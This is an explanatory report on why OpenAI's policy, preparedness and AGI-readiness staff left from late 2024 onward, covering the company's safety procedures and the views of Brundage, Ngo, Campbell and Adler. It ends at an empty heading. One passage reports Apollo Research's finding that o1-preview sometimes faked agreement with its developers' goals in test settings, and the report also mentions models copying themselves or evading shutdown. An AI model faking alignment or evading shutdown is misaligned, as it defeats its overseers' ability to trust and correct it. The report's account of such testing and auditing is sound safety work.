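# Departures of policy, preparedness and readiness staff from OpenAI since late 2024

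## The jobs these people held and the state of OpenAI's safety staff in autumn 2024

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI employs people to judge whether its models are safe to release, study their effects on the economy and advise on how governments should respond. Many of these people left between October 2024 and October 2026. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024, and David Robinson, who led work on the company's safety reports, resigned in October 2026.

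This report counts a departure if the person left OpenAI in or after October 2024 and had worked there on policy, AGI readiness, risk testing, safety research, model policy, economic research or the company's mission. It mentions other staff, and safety researchers who left earlier in 2024, only as context. A move to another job inside OpenAI is a reassignment. Dismissals and team closures are also separate categories, since a company can close a team and still employ all its members. The report includes motives only where the people who left stated them.

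### Who controlled the company

In 2024 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024), a critical essay by a law professor, describes the arrangement. Most of the nonprofit's directors had no financial stake in the business, and their duty to pursue safe AGI came before any return to shareholders. They could hire and fire the chief executive. They could also declare that OpenAI had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft and other partners would lose any further right to its technology.

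The board had used its strongest power once, in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's 770 employees, Brundage among them, signed a letter calling for Altman's return, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, an article on Brundage's resignation. Altman soon came back, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats. So when a rule of 2024 gave the board the last word over the chief executive, everyone at the company knew how the last attempt to use it had gone. (OpenAI replaced this structure in October 2025.)

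In May 2024 OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of its first members. By September he had left, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and board member, had become its chair. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI declined to explain Altman's departure when asked.

### What each team did

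Brundage led two of these teams, Policy Research and then AGI Readiness. He writes in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that their work included starting the company's external red teaming program, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and leading work on its first several system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with major models. The teams also published research on regulating advanced AI and controlling computing hardware. As senior adviser, Brundage told executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do before it built more powerful systems, and he separately considered whether the rest of the world was ready for them.

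Economic Research, led by Pamela Mishkin, studied how AI affects work and the economy. It was a sub-team of AGI Readiness until shortly before October 2024, then moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. That autumn, Josh Achiam was building a newer team, Mission Alignment, to promote OpenAI's stated mission inside and outside the company.

The Preparedness team tested models for catastrophic risks, forecast when those risks might arrive and proposed safeguards. Safety Systems was a larger organization. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a news item on the company's safety groups, it dealt with the risks of models already in use.

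Model policy is the work of deciding how a model should answer sensitive requests, such as those from a user who mentions self-harm. OpenAI's testers check that a model refuses what the policy forbids and that it answers harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. The people who write the policy therefore decide which answers count as mistakes in these tests.

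### From training to release

The procedure in force that autumn was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which the company published in December 2023. It concerned catastrophic risk, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or death or severe harm to many people. The Preparedness team scored models in four categories:

- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
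- persuasion
- model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself, evade shutdown or do AI research unaided

The possible scores were low, medium, high and critical. For example, a model rated medium if it gave experts meaningfully better help in making a known biological threat, and high if it gave such help to someone with an introductory undergraduate course in biology. The team scored each model before and after safeguards were added. OpenAI committed to releasing only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and to continuing development only of those that scored high or below.

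The team was supposed to test models before, during and after training, including versions specially trained for misuse, to see something close to the worst case. Each month it reported to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee drawn from across the company, assessed the evidence for any change in a risk level, and its chair forwarded the case to the leadership with a draft plan. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive had chosen, made the decision for the leadership. The board automatically received the documents and could reverse the decision.

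The advisory group had less power than this sequence suggests. OpenAI's leadership appointed its members and chair after consulting the board. OpenAI also stated that leadership could make decisions without the group, which had no power to "filibuster". In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the framework was better than he expected, but vague in several places and dependent on people honoring its spirit. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, reducing the levels to two, High and Critical. The advisory group still only made recommendations.

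The model o1-preview went through this process a few weeks before Brundage resigned. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), dated September 12, 2024, describes tests throughout training and a final round before launch. Outside red teamers worked on successive versions from early August. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own, received an early version on August 26 and o1-preview on September 3. It finished its evaluation on September 9, after six days with o1-preview. METR found the model no better than the best public one at long autonomous tasks, but could not confidently set an upper limit on its abilities, partly because small changes to the surrounding software had substantially improved its performance.

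Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their overseers, reported that o1-preview sometimes faked agreement with its developers' goals in artificial settings. Apollo did not believe the model could cause a catastrophe that way, but recommended basic monitoring when the model acted as an agent in high-stakes settings.

The Safety Advisory Group rated o1-preview medium risk overall. It rated the model medium for persuasion and for chemical and biological threats, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. To be cautious, it assumed that the safeguards had not lowered any of these ratings. OpenAI's own rules allowed it to release a model only if the model was rated medium or lower.

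The Preparedness team tested a near-final version of the model, which solved 26.7% of a set of high-school-level hacking problems. The final version solved 43%. On a test of real software repairs, the score rose from 28.4% to 41.4%. OpenAI judged that the classification should stand, which is defensible because the hacking score was still 0% on college-level problems. But a tester who objected to a release would have been relying on results from a slightly weaker model.

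The system card was the last step and the only public one. It contains the test results and the advisory group's ratings but does not describe the leadership's decision, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether anyone had objected. OpenAI's acknowledgements at the end include Robinson, Lilian Weng, Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler, all of whom later left.

| Role | Where it could object | Who could overrule it |
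|---|---|---|
| Policy Research and AGI Readiness | Advice to executives and the board; safeguards suggested to Preparedness | The executives and the board |
| Preparedness | Risk scores, monthly reports, requests for urgent review | The Safety Advisory Group's chair, then the chief executive |
| Safety Systems | Evidence of misuse; proposed safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group's chair, then the chief executive |
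| Model policy | The rules for a model's answers | No separate step in the framework |
| Economic Research | Published findings | OpenAI's internal review of publications |
| Mission Alignment | Argument with colleagues and leaders | No separate step in the framework |
| Safety Advisory Group | Risk ratings and recommendations | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Chief executive | The final decision | The board |

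Formally, nobody below the chief executive could stop a release. The staff could present evidence to people who had that power, but this took time they did not always have. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is the best-documented case. Three anonymous people told The Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team had felt pressed to hurry the new catastrophic-risk tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began. The testing took one week, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes one of the sources as saying, "We basically failed at the process".

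An OpenAI spokesman conceded that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners, Windows Central reported. A representative of the Preparedness team told the Post that the timing had been "squeezed", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. Both sides agree that the schedule was tight but disagree about whether it made the tests worse.

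### How many were left

In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, said in August that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained, a loss of nearly half (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

Kokotajlo based the figure on his own knowledge of his former colleagues. Goldman named ten people who had left, including the superalignment team's two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and the cofounder John Schulman. Kokotajlo himself makes eleven, so at least three of the fourteen are unnamed. Kokotajlo's starting and remaining totals are also approximate. If there were 28 to 32 people at the start and 15 to 17 remained, between 39% and 53% could have left. Obsolete later repeated the claim as "more than half", which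 is more than Kokotajlo said.

His count covers people concerned with the long-term dangers of AGI. It leaves out staff who worked on the safety of existing products, and it is unclear whether it included policy advisers such as Brundage. Some former members of the superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could continue similar work. Meanwhile, OpenAI grew from 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024. As a share of these totals, his count fell from about 4% (30 people) to about 1% (16 people), though the dates do not match exactly.

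Kokotajlo described the exits as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up", and said he could not speak to everyone's reasons. He thought that people focused on AGI safety were losing influence, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

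### What leavers were free to say

Kokotajlo could talk to reporters because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Kelsey Piper of Vox made its terms public in May 2024, in reporting quoted by Willison (2024). The agreement barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all the company equity they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars.

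Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he called the provision an embarrassment and said he had not known about it. Vox then published leaked documents that cast doubt on his account. Business Insider reported that one of them, dated April 10, 2023, bore Altman's signature. This makes his ignorance harder to believe, though it does not prove he had read the clause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company's team had noticed it only about a month earlier. But according to Vox passages quoted by the blogger Hasnain, Kwon had signed a termination letter that gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release or lose vested equity.

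On May 23 OpenAI released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms and told them it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also notified current staff. People who left from October onward could therefore criticize the company without that threat to their equity. Ordinary duties of confidentiality are separate, however, so they might still have been unable to describe the meeting in which a decision was made, even if they were free to call the decision reckless.

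The dispute over what Altman knew about the exit terms continued after OpenAI dropped them. In April 2025, Todor Markov gave a declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov was one of the researchers on Goldman's list and by then worked at Anthropic, a rival AI company. Fortune (2025) reported that he called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the terms.

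## Miles Brundage's resignation and the end of the AGI Readiness team

Miles Brundage announced his resignation on October 23, 2024, five months after OpenAI released most former employees from its non-disparagement terms. His last day was October 25. He explained his decision in a Substack post answering questions he expected, and confirmed there that OpenAI was splitting up AGI Readiness, the team he led.

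### Six years at OpenAI

Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018 as a research scientist on its Policy team. He had a doctorate from Arizona State University in the human and social dimensions of science and technology, and had worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford and briefly at the US Department of Energy. At OpenAI he became head of policy research and then senior adviser for AGI readiness, which he called "essentially my dream job".

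During his early years there, OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model it at first held back in February 2019 because it feared misuse. Brundage co-wrote a paper that month on the model's policy implications, according to Obsolete. His six co-authors included Ilya Sutskever and three people who later helped start Anthropic: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark.

In addition to their work on the red teaming program and the first system cards, Brundage's teams later published research on the effects of language models on society and on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. He also helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules on what its staff could publish.

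### Why he left

Brundage wrote that he wanted to influence AI from outside the industry. The first reason he gave was that his job left him no time for several research topics he thought important. He also believed some of that work would have more effect if he did it outside a company. He hoped to work on topics including forecasts of AI progress, safety regulation, the economic effects of AI and the control of computing hardware.

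Brundage also found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him, because OpenAI had become so prominent and its output was reviewed from so many angles. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits, though he had not always agreed with OpenAI's approach, and said that "for me the constraints have become too much". He gave no example of a paper that the company had blocked, so it is unclear whether his difficulty came from refusals, delays or requests for changes.

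Brundage also left to be less biased. He found it hard to be impartial about an organization while working closely with its people every day, and was sure that some bias had crept into his work despite his efforts. He also thought the public was right to be suspicious of policy ideas from people with a financial interest in them. He believed that AI was improving very quickly and that governments needed to act sooner, but people often dismissed this as hype when it came from an AI company. He expected to lose some inside information by leaving, but thought public evidence was enough to make his case.

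Finally, Brundage had done much of what he set out to do. He had told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI lacked, and he believed he could do more from outside the company to help the rest of the world prepare for AGI. He did not publish his advice or say whether OpenAI had followed it.

Brundage said each of these reasons had played a part, but he could not say which mattered most. He did not list a dispute over a particular model or a loss of trust in OpenAI's leaders. By contrast, Jan Leike, the joint head of superalignment, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

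### What he meant by "not ready"

In the post's most widely quoted line, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He added that the world was not ready either. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most advanced models.

Brundage disliked the phrase AGI because it suggests a single moment at which everything changes. His team had been working on a scale of AI levels instead, and he hoped to publish a paper on it with OpenAI. He used "ready for AGI" more broadly, to mean being able to build, release and govern ever more powerful AI in a way that is safe, secure and good for people.

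He also did not think OpenAI's leaders would find his answer controversial. Sam Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, were among the 29 people he thanked for comments on earlier drafts, so he is unlikely to have badly misrepresented their view, though this does not prove that they agreed.

He then distinguished being ready from being on track to be ready in time. He left open whether OpenAI and the world were on track, which he thought depended on safety culture inside the companies, how regulation changed their incentives, how fast AI advanced, and how hard it proved to make safe. He considered recent additions to OpenAI's board steps in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career. He expected that within a few years at most, dozens of companies would have systems capable of causing a catastrophe.

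Brundage was describing unfinished work across the whole industry. It was still serious for OpenAI's own readiness adviser to publish this, because the company was selling products and raising money on the promise of more powerful systems.

Brundage thought a job at OpenAI, particularly in safety or security, was one of the most useful that most people could have. In his farewell message to colleagues, which Obsolete reproduced in full, he urged them to speak up. Some had told him they were sad to lose someone willing to raise concerns. He replied that people usually overestimate the downsides of doing so, and that OpenAI would not make the right decisions "if we succumb to groupthink". He also warned that the company had limited time to improve its culture and procedures, including those for using new models internally.

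### Where the team and its work went

OpenAI reassigned the staff of AGI Readiness. Pamela Mishkin's economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, a former chief economist of the US Commerce Department. Some economists later left over what OpenAI would publish. Brundage wrote that the others would go to various teams, which he did not name. He was also working with Josh Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team that OpenAI closed in early 2026.

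Few people lost their jobs at OpenAI when the AGI Readiness team closed, at least at first. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage on policy for advanced AI, resigned soon afterward, citing both his departure and the end of the team.

Neither Brundage's post nor OpenAI's public statement named a successor to advise the executives and the board on how prepared the company was. Brundage also did not say who had decided to break up the team, or whether that decision came before he decided to resign. His resignation may have led to the closure, or the plan to close the team may have made it easier for him to leave.

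An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC, "We fully support Miles' decision to pursue his policy research outside industry", and added that independence would let him have a wider impact. The statement did not cover the limits on publishing, the closure of the team or his assessment of AGI readiness.

OpenAI also offered to support his next project with money, API credits and early access to models, and assured him that it would not ask to review his work before publication. Brundage appreciated the offer but had not yet accepted it, because he worried that it might reduce his independence or appear to.

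### How the press described it

CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team* linked the news to the closure of superalignment in May. OpenAI had indeed closed two teams concerned with advanced AI within six months, but they did different work. Superalignment did technical research, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. AGI Readiness mostly gave advice and wrote about policy. It also had a part in red teaming and system cards, so calling it a "safety team" is loose but not false.

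CNBC quoted the line about nobody being ready but not the comment about OpenAI's leaders that followed it. Quartz also left that comment out. Without it, the line reads more like an accusation.

Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, included the comment and noted that Brundage had avoided openly attacking the company. But Meyer also wrote that OpenAI had placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on Brundage's published research. Brundage had written that the constraints had "become too much" for him, which could mean that the rules had tightened or that he had lost patience with them.

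Meyer suggested a reason that Brundage had not given, writing that losing the economists to Chatterji may have been "a final straw". OpenAI had hired several senior policy people, including Anna Makanju, Chris Lehane and Chatterji, and Brundage's job had narrowed over the years. The economists' move was already settled when Brundage announced his exit, which is consistent with Meyer's suggestion. But Brundage did not immediately respond to Meyer's questions, and his post does not connect the two events.

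Obsolete suggested that OpenAI's reported plan to turn its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation might have influenced the timing of Brundage's exit. This is possible, but he did not cite the plan as a reason. He had been concerned when OpenAI first created a for-profit arm in 2019, because the nonprofit status was part of what had attracted him. He came around after looking at the details and finding that many colleagues had raised the same concern.

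Garrison Lovely, who wrote the same article, offered an explanation for Brundage's mild tone. Leaving loudly over safety concerns may put pressure on the company to change, but it may also deter people who share those concerns from working there, so someone who still thought OpenAI could improve might hold back. Lovely also accepted that Brundage might simply have had few complaints. Brundage had more ordinary reasons for tact as well, since he was still an employee, had shown OpenAI's chief executive a draft and was considering an offer of support from the company.

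Obsolete was less cautious than these accounts in a later article, where it wrote that Brundage, by citing publishing constraints, had suggested OpenAI was restricting what he could say publicly about AI risks. That goes further than his own account. He had complained that he could not publish on all the topics he cared about, and he made his bluntest public warning, that OpenAI was not ready, while he still worked there.

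### His later criticism of OpenAI

Brundage became more openly critical after he left. In March 2025 OpenAI published a document on its approach to safety that contrasted two views of how AGI would arrive. On the older view, AGI would come as a sudden jump, so developers should practice for it by treating weak systems with great caution. OpenAI now expected gradual progress and favored iterative deployment, releasing systems in steps and correcting problems as they appear. The company cited its decision to hold back GPT-2 as an example of the older approach, in a passage that Zvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*.

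Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reported Brundage's response on X. Brundage praised most of the document but rejected its account of GPT-2, whose release he had worked on closely. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, so the release was an early case of iterative deployment. He denied that anyone had based the decision on a belief in a sudden jump.

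Brundage worried that if OpenAI taught its staff that its caution over GPT-2 had been a mistake, people who raised concerns might need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company would act. Without such evidence, the rule would be, in his words, to "just keep shipping". He considered that a very dangerous attitude toward advanced AI.

Brundage has a good case on the facts of the release. OpenAI gave a few news outlets a limited demonstration of GPT-2, then released a partial version, and the full model months later. It is harder to check what the people involved believed about AGI at the time, and Brundage was defending a decision he had taken part in. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

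His language was much harsher a year later, when OpenAI agreed to terms for the US military's use of its models. A Verge report reprinted by TechYes cited a person familiar with the talks as saying that the terms allowed any technically legal use, which might include analyzing bulk data on Americans. Brundage wrote on X that, given what outside lawyers and the Pentagon were saying, OpenAI's employees should assume by default that the company had "caved + framed it as not caving". He also accused OpenAI of mistreating Anthropic.

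On March 3, 2026, Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* described a contract amendment that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. Altman added that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without another amendment. The new text met part of the objection, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" make it less clear what happens to information the military gathers incidentally.

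Neither episode is much evidence of why Brundage resigned. OpenAI wrote the safety document and made the Pentagon deal after he left, so his opinion of the company may have changed in response to them.

### AVERI

In his farewell post, Brundage wrote that companies may cut corners on safety because each expects its rivals to do so and none can check. His main work since leaving grew out of this problem. He wanted to find ways for a company to prove that it was acting safely without revealing valuable or dangerous information.

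In 2025 Brundage cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that launched publicly on January 15, 2026. He wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. In these audits, independent experts would check a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against set standards. They would need secure access to information the company does not publish.

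AVERI intends to run some pilot audits to show how they could be done, but it does not plan to become a large auditing firm. Brundage told Kahn (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026) that existing accounting and testing companies, or new startups, could do that work.

Brundage linked the project to his old job. He told Kahn that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" because nobody forced them to work with outside experts. This fairly described OpenAI in 2024, when the company wrote its own Preparedness Framework and appointed the committee that applied it.

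*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan in detail. Its co-authors include two of Brundage's former OpenAI colleagues, Steven Adler and Girish Sastry, though not every co-author endorses every claim. The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much confidence an audit can provide. Level 1 is close to current practice, with some outside testing but limited access, as in METR's six days with o1-preview. Level 4 would be reliable enough to support an international treaty.

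AVERI also wants auditors to examine whole companies as well as single models. Brundage argued for this in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), an interview for the legal website Lawfare. He also discussed weaknesses in two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI's own procedure illustrates the argument for auditing companies, since someone who tests a finished model can measure what it does but cannot tell whether the company ignored an objection before releasing it.

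Companies do not want outsiders to see their private tests, which is an obstacle to auditing. Sean McGregor, a colleague of Brundage's at AVERI, has built a tool called BenchRisk that rates the quality of AI tests. An auditor could apply it inside a company and then vouch for the company's tests without publishing them. AVERI is also considering a body to inspect auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. An AI version might have the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation.

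If no law requires audits, Brundage expects pressure on companies to come from insurers, investors and large customers, each of whom could demand an audit before doing business. Insurers have already shown interest, and one of them, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to AVERI.

By its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff for two years. No single donor had provided most of the money. Some came from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, whom Brundage described to Kahn as people who "know where the bodies are buried".

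OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Thinking Machines Lab have all offered AVERI API credits. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview with Brundage, reports that AVERI accepts credits from frontier developers but no cash. This seems to settle the question he left open in 2024, when OpenAI offered him both cash and credits. The policy reduces AVERI's dependence on the companies it wants others to audit, though free use of their models still has value. The AI Underwriting Company also has an interest, since audits would help it check whether its customers meet its standards.

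Brundage still runs AVERI. He is also a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and advises the research groups Epoch AI and RAND, according to his profile at the institute.

Support for outside checks grew during 2026. By September, several AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) noted. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted to make audits mandatory. Many other groups were working toward the same goal, so AVERI's influence is hard to measure.

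There was still no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. On September 12 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, asked Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, about the idea. Chiodo agreed that auditors need access to people and thought documents alone were of little use. But he worried that evaluators working inside a company would make friends among the staff and find it harder to criticize the company. Brundage had made much the same point about himself when he left OpenAI.

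## The policy and governance researchers who left between November 2024 and January 2025

Three more researchers who had worked with Brundage left OpenAI within about five weeks of his last day. Richard Ngo resigned on November 13, 2024, Steven Adler left in mid-November, and Rosie Campbell left at the end of the month. Adler did not announce his departure until January 27, 2025, so the press reported it as new.

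### Richard Ngo

Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021 after working as a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. He was on the Governance team, where he forecast the abilities and risks of advanced AI, according to Manifold's *Dreamers and Doomers*, a podcast interview with him. Brundage was his boss. Ngo was already well known among AI safety researchers, partly for co-writing the paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* noted that Lilian Weng, the vice president of research and safety, had announced her own resignation a week earlier.

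Ngo explained his decision to leave in a Slack message to colleagues, which he also posted on X. "There was no single main driver of my decision," he wrote, according to Data Center Dynamics. He said he still had many "unanswered questions" about events at the company over the previous twelve months, and that these left him less confident that his work at OpenAI would do lasting good.

He did not name the events. The twelve months began in mid-November 2023, when the board fired Altman, and included the closure of the superalignment team and the dispute over exit agreements.

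Ngo then turned to OpenAI's mission, which he summarized as making AGI go well. He thought the "making AGI" part was well on track, but he and others had gradually realized how much harder it was to contribute "in a robustly positive way" to the "go well" part, especially to preventing existential risks to humanity.

Data Center Dynamics claimed in its headline that Ngo had quit over concerns about a departure from this mission, which is stronger than what he wrote. He called the original goal "insanely ambitious", and his remark could partly be about how hard the problem is for anyone. For example, someone who forecasts AI progress may do the work well and still not know whether it makes AGI safer or only helps a company build it sooner.

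In a later online discussion about why people leave AI companies, Ngo wrote that the untrustworthiness of OpenAI's leaders had been a significant factor in his decision, but that bad safety policies had not. He wished OpenAI would adopt a few specific measures, above all better security. But he said that if that had been his reason for leaving, he would have tried harder to find out what security the company had and would have objected internally first.

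Ngo had some sympathy for the companies on safety policy. He found it very hard to know which policies made sense at this stage, and thought that many that safety advocates had pushed for, including some of his own, were valuable mostly as signals. He saw non-disparagement agreements as more a matter of how a company is governed. His complaint about OpenAI was therefore narrower than the label "safety researcher quits" suggests, but more personal, because it concerned the people in charge.

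He told colleagues in a message that he had "really enjoyed" his time at OpenAI, Transformer reported, and that he hoped those who stayed would be clear about when their decisions actually served the mission. He also warned that the scale of AGI could amplify people's biases, rationalizations and tribalism.

Ngo was not immediately looking for another job and planned to do mostly independent research on AI governance and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to his profile on the website of MATS, a research training program, he has since worked as an independent researcher on how smaller agents combine into larger ones, and how the larger agents then change the values of the smaller ones. In December 2025 he published *The Gentle Romance*, a collection of 22 science fiction stories about AI.

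### Rosie Campbell

Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies and processes for its API, which lets other developers build on its models. She later moved to Policy Research, where she worked closely with Brundage and led Policy Frontiers, a team that tried to anticipate important policy questions few people were studying. She listed three of these questions in *Rosie Campbell*, a Roots of Progress Institute profile she wrote while still at OpenAI: how to govern AI agents, how AI affects what people know and believe, and the ethics of digital minds.

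She told her colleagues on Slack that she was leaving after almost three and a half years, and published the message on Substack days later, as Futurism's *I've been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* reported. She linked her decision to Brundage's departure and the end of the AGI Readiness team, after which she believed she could pursue the mission of safe and beneficial AGI more effectively from outside OpenAI.

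Campbell was grateful that OpenAI had supported her work on tests for dangerous capabilities, digital sentience (whether an AI system could have experiences) and the governance of agents. She called this a "neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research" and thought it became important for anyone who took the possibility of transformative AI seriously. She wrote that not seeing a place to continue it at OpenAI broke her heart a little.

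Her message shows that reassigning the AGI Readiness staff did not guarantee that their research could continue, particularly on a subject as far from OpenAI's products as digital sentience.

She also had broader doubts. She had been "unsettled by some of the shifts" over roughly the past year and by the loss of many people who had shaped OpenAI's culture. She did not say what the shifts were. But she left her colleagues some advice, which gives an idea of what worried her:

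- The mission is not simply to build AGI, and much remains to be done to ensure that it benefits humanity.
- OpenAI's current approach to safety might not be enough for the far more powerful systems it expected could arrive this decade.
- People should try to say true things even when they are inconvenient.
- They should treat what they are building with more gravity than an ordinary technology product.

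The first point is close to Ngo's distinction between making AGI and making it go well. The second is a warning about future systems, and Campbell did not criticize any particular test or release. Futurism described her as leaving amid concerns about OpenAI's safety practices, which is fair if "practices" includes plans for later models. Futurism also wrote that Brundage's resignation led OpenAI to dissolve his team, but Campbell did not say so.

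Campbell planned to take a break and then look for gaps in AI safety and policy before choosing a job. Her questions included how far capability tests could serve as an approach to safety and where they fell short. She later became managing director of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI consciousness and welfare, according to MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)*. She now works full time on this subject, one of those she could no longer see a place for at OpenAI.

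### Steven Adler

Adler joined in December 2020, when OpenAI had about 180 employees. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview recorded in spring 2025 for the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he divided his four years there into four stages, the first of which was running product safety. OpenAI had no content policy when he arrived, and its filter for harmful text was very inaccurate, so he worked on what customers could do with the models and how to detect violations.

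He then led the deployment of GPT-4 from shortly before the end of its training until OpenAI approved the first early uses. After that he moved into governance, where he and Campbell led tests for dangerous capabilities. Finally, he worked on AI agents and AGI readiness under Brundage. He also co-wrote a paper on personhood credentials, which would let people prove online that they are human, ideally without giving up their privacy.

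Adler left in mid-November, as BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'* reported, but waited about ten weeks to say so publicly. He announced it on the day US technology investors panicked over DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The timing made his comments about an AI race unusually topical, but the panic cannot have prompted his exit because he had left long before it.

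*Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes posts on X in which Adler called a race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He wrote that no lab had solved alignment, and that the faster they raced, the less likely anyone was to solve it in time. Even if one company wanted to develop AGI responsibly, he argued, rivals could cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to speed up. He hoped the labs would be candid about the safety regulation needed to stop this. He was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development and wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for him to need retirement savings.

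Adler said little there about OpenAI itself. He called his time at the company a wild ride and said he would miss many parts of it. He did not say that he resigned because of the race, though it would be reasonable to guess that someone so frightened by it did not want to work for one of the companies in it. Nolan asked him for more details but did not get an immediate reply.

#### His criticism of OpenAI

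Adler said in the interview that when he joined OpenAI, new employees learned that it was a research lab that also had a product business. About halfway through his time there, a speaker opened a safety off-site by describing OpenAI as a product company that was also a research lab. Adler asked the 60 or 70 people in the room whether they had been at OpenAI before it had a commercial business, and about four said they had. He thought the change in outlook was understandable given how much the staff had changed.

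He also thought his colleagues were taking it on faith that AI would not improve too quickly for people to control. He knew of no rigorous analysis by OpenAI of what would happen if AI systems began to improve themselves, though he accepted that a company might have good reasons to keep such an analysis private. As an AGI Readiness researcher, he should have been more likely than most of his colleagues to know if one existed.

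But by then OpenAI was sharing less information internally. Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that even his team, whose job was to advise on readiness for new models, sometimes found it hard to tell which models were coming and what they would be able to do. He argued that if nobody inside OpenAI objects to a release, the more likely explanation is that they do not know enough to object.

Adler was disappointed that OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write down their safety plans. A developer whose model caused a catastrophe could have been liable if the developer had acted unreasonably, for instance by ignoring its own plan. By his account, OpenAI's executives implied that they objected because such rules should be federal, but he did not believe they would have supported a federal version either.

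#### His criticism of the industry

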